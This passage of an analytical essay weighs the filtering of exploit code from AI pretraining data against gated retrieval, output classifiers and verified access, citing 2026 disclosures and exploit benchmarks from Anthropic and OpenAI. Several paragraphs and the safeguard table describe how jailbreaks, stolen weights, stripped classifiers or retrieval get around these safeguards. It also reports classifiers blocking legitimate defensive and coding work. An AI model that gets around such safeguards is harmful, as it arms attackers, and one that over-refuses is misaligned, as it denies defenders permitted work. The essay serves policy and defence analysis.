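Filtering also allows gated retrieval, in which the developer keeps exploits out of the training data, stores them in a separate database, and lets the model search that database only when it is working for an approved user. This works because a filtered model can still use what it reads, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering. The developer could also publish the model's weights while keeping the database private.

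For public exploits, though, restricting access to the database achieves little, because an attacker can build their own from Metasploit and public archives. They would lack only the developer's selection and organisation of the material. Gated retrieval makes much more sense for documents that aren't public, such as reports on the thousands of unpatched candidate flaws that Anthropic's models have found.

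Gated retrieval also has a simpler alternative, in which the developer trains the model on the exploits and lifts the classifier for approved users. Those users then get a model that has learned the subject, and the experiments with hacking libraries suggest that looking things up may be a poor replacement for that. The advantage of the filtered model is that an attacker who jailbreaks it or steals its weights gets a model that never learned the exploits, so he has to supply them himself.

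| Safeguard | On a hosted model | On an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | Blocks many attackers, and the developer can adjust it at any time | An attacker can leave it out |
| Verified access | Spares professionals from the blocks | Fails once somebody shares a copy |
| Filter | Leaves less for a jailbreak to extract, though search may restore it | Stays in every copy until somebody trains the model on the missing text |
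| Filter with a gated library | Gives approved users the material back | Protects private material, but attackers can collect public exploits themselves |

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has come closest to describing a reduction in what a model knows about attacks. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, a week after announcing Project Glasswing, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which presumably means reducing them more than other abilities. Anthropic didn't explain the method in the announcement. It could have filtered documents, left out certain training tasks or penalised certain answers, and what we can learn about the value of a filter depends on what it did.

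In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, which confirms SecurityWeek's report that it left out offensive cyber training. In an earlier system card, Anthropic similarly attributed Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skills to general ability because it considered targeted training an unlikely source.

Leaving out this training did not stop Opus 5 from becoming much better at writing exploits. With safeguards switched off, Anthropic tested three models on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's:

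| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The UK AI Security Institute judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small company networks with weak security. The gap was larger in the test described earlier, where Opus 5 produced 4 exploits and Mythos 5 produced 13. The institute's finding weakens Opus 5 as evidence that a developer can hold back a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities while its general ability rises. Neither test measured the effect of a filter, though.

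eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits. Refusals are stricter for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. At launch, only a small group of testers had full access to the model's cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

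OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the EU's AI Act, lists source code, technical documentation and text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It says that OpenAI filtered the data "for quality and safety" and may use keyword rules and classifiers to remove illegal content. An exploit filter would need the same tools, but most published exploits are legal, so a filter for illegal content would not target them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in its pretraining data, but does not say what OpenAI added or removed.

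Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data in similarly general terms. It mentions "deduplication and classification" as filtering methods and uses the same words for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5.

None of these statements reports that a company removed public exploit code from its pretraining data, though either company may have done so without disclosing it. Their published cyber safeguards mostly control what a finished model will do and for whom, and the two statements about Anthropic's training don't mention deleting documents.

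Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks rates them partly by how much they add to the tools an attacker already has. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a popular logging program. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is the argument from counterfactual availability, with a baseline that moves as other tools improve. Yet Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits, partly because attackers can sometimes build them from public reports and patches. It apparently considers knowledge of a public flaw harmless but turning it into an attack dangerous, and a pretraining filter mainly affects the knowledge.

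The two companies' dates also affect the case for filtering only recent exploits. The calculation above was based on an assumed delay of 120 days between collecting data and releasing a model. Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 and came out on 24 July, less than three months later. Some of Astra's data dates from as late as 6 August, 28 days before the model's release. If that data included new exploits, OpenAI would have needed to hold them back for another 15 days to match the 43-day median for patching. The danger is probably smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI's own crawl of the web ended around May.

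### What a filter costs

Filtering takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues completed all their filtering in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, using less than 1% of the computation that training needed. The percentage could be lower for a larger model, because training on each token takes more computation but classifying it does not. But an exploit filter might have to classify more documents. Words such as "overflow" and "injection" are common in ordinary programming text, so a keyword list would send a lot of it to the classifier.

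Finding a filter that works may cost more than running it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when it was added as a second step after a cheaper classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions instead of lower. A developer may therefore have to train several models to learn whether its filter works.

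The filter would also have to cover more than web pages. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of Astra's training data, and it may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. If an unfiltered model writes training text for a filtered one, that text could restore some of the deleted knowledge.

The most important drawback of filtering here would be any loss of skill in secure coding or defence. No published experiment appears to compare models trained with and without security text on how safely they write code or how well they fix flaws and detect attacks.

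The nearest evidence comes from filtering weapons information. The filter that Chen and colleagues chose caused no significant drop in scores on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science or general knowledge. But it also removed fairly little weapons knowledge, so little effect on other subjects would be expected. The model's score on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Stricter settings mainly hurt chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the one being filtered. For an exploit filter, the closest harmless subjects include debugging and secure programming.

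The test of code isn't very reassuring either. It measured how well the model predicted existing code, so a model could do well by accurately predicting insecure code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, up from the previous model's 53.4%, even though Anthropic had tried to reduce its cyber skills. But that test also doesn't measure security, and other improvements could have hidden a loss.

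Even a small loss in how safely the model writes code could be expensive, because many more people use these models to write software than to attack it. Suppose programmers accept 100 million pieces of code a year from the developer in the example, and one in 10,000 contains a flaw that costs somebody $1,000. Those flaws would cost $10 million a year. If filtering made them 7% more common, the extra $700,000 would cancel the filter's entire net value, even before allowing for a classifier. If the filtered model wrote code just as safely, the filter's net value would not change. The five-model experiment proposed earlier could measure this at little extra cost, since the researchers would only have to give the same models some defensive tasks too.

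Classifiers also burden defenders, as their developers acknowledge. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might sometimes block legitimate defensive work.

A developer can loosen a classifier after release and set different limits for different models. Anthropic used the same cyber classifier for Fable 5 and Opus 5, but let Opus 5 users search source code for flaws, which the classifier restricts on Fable 5. But if a filter removed too much text from the training data, the developer would have to train the model further on that text or use retrieval to supply it. Anyone who had downloaded an open-weight version would have to do the same or wait for a new version.
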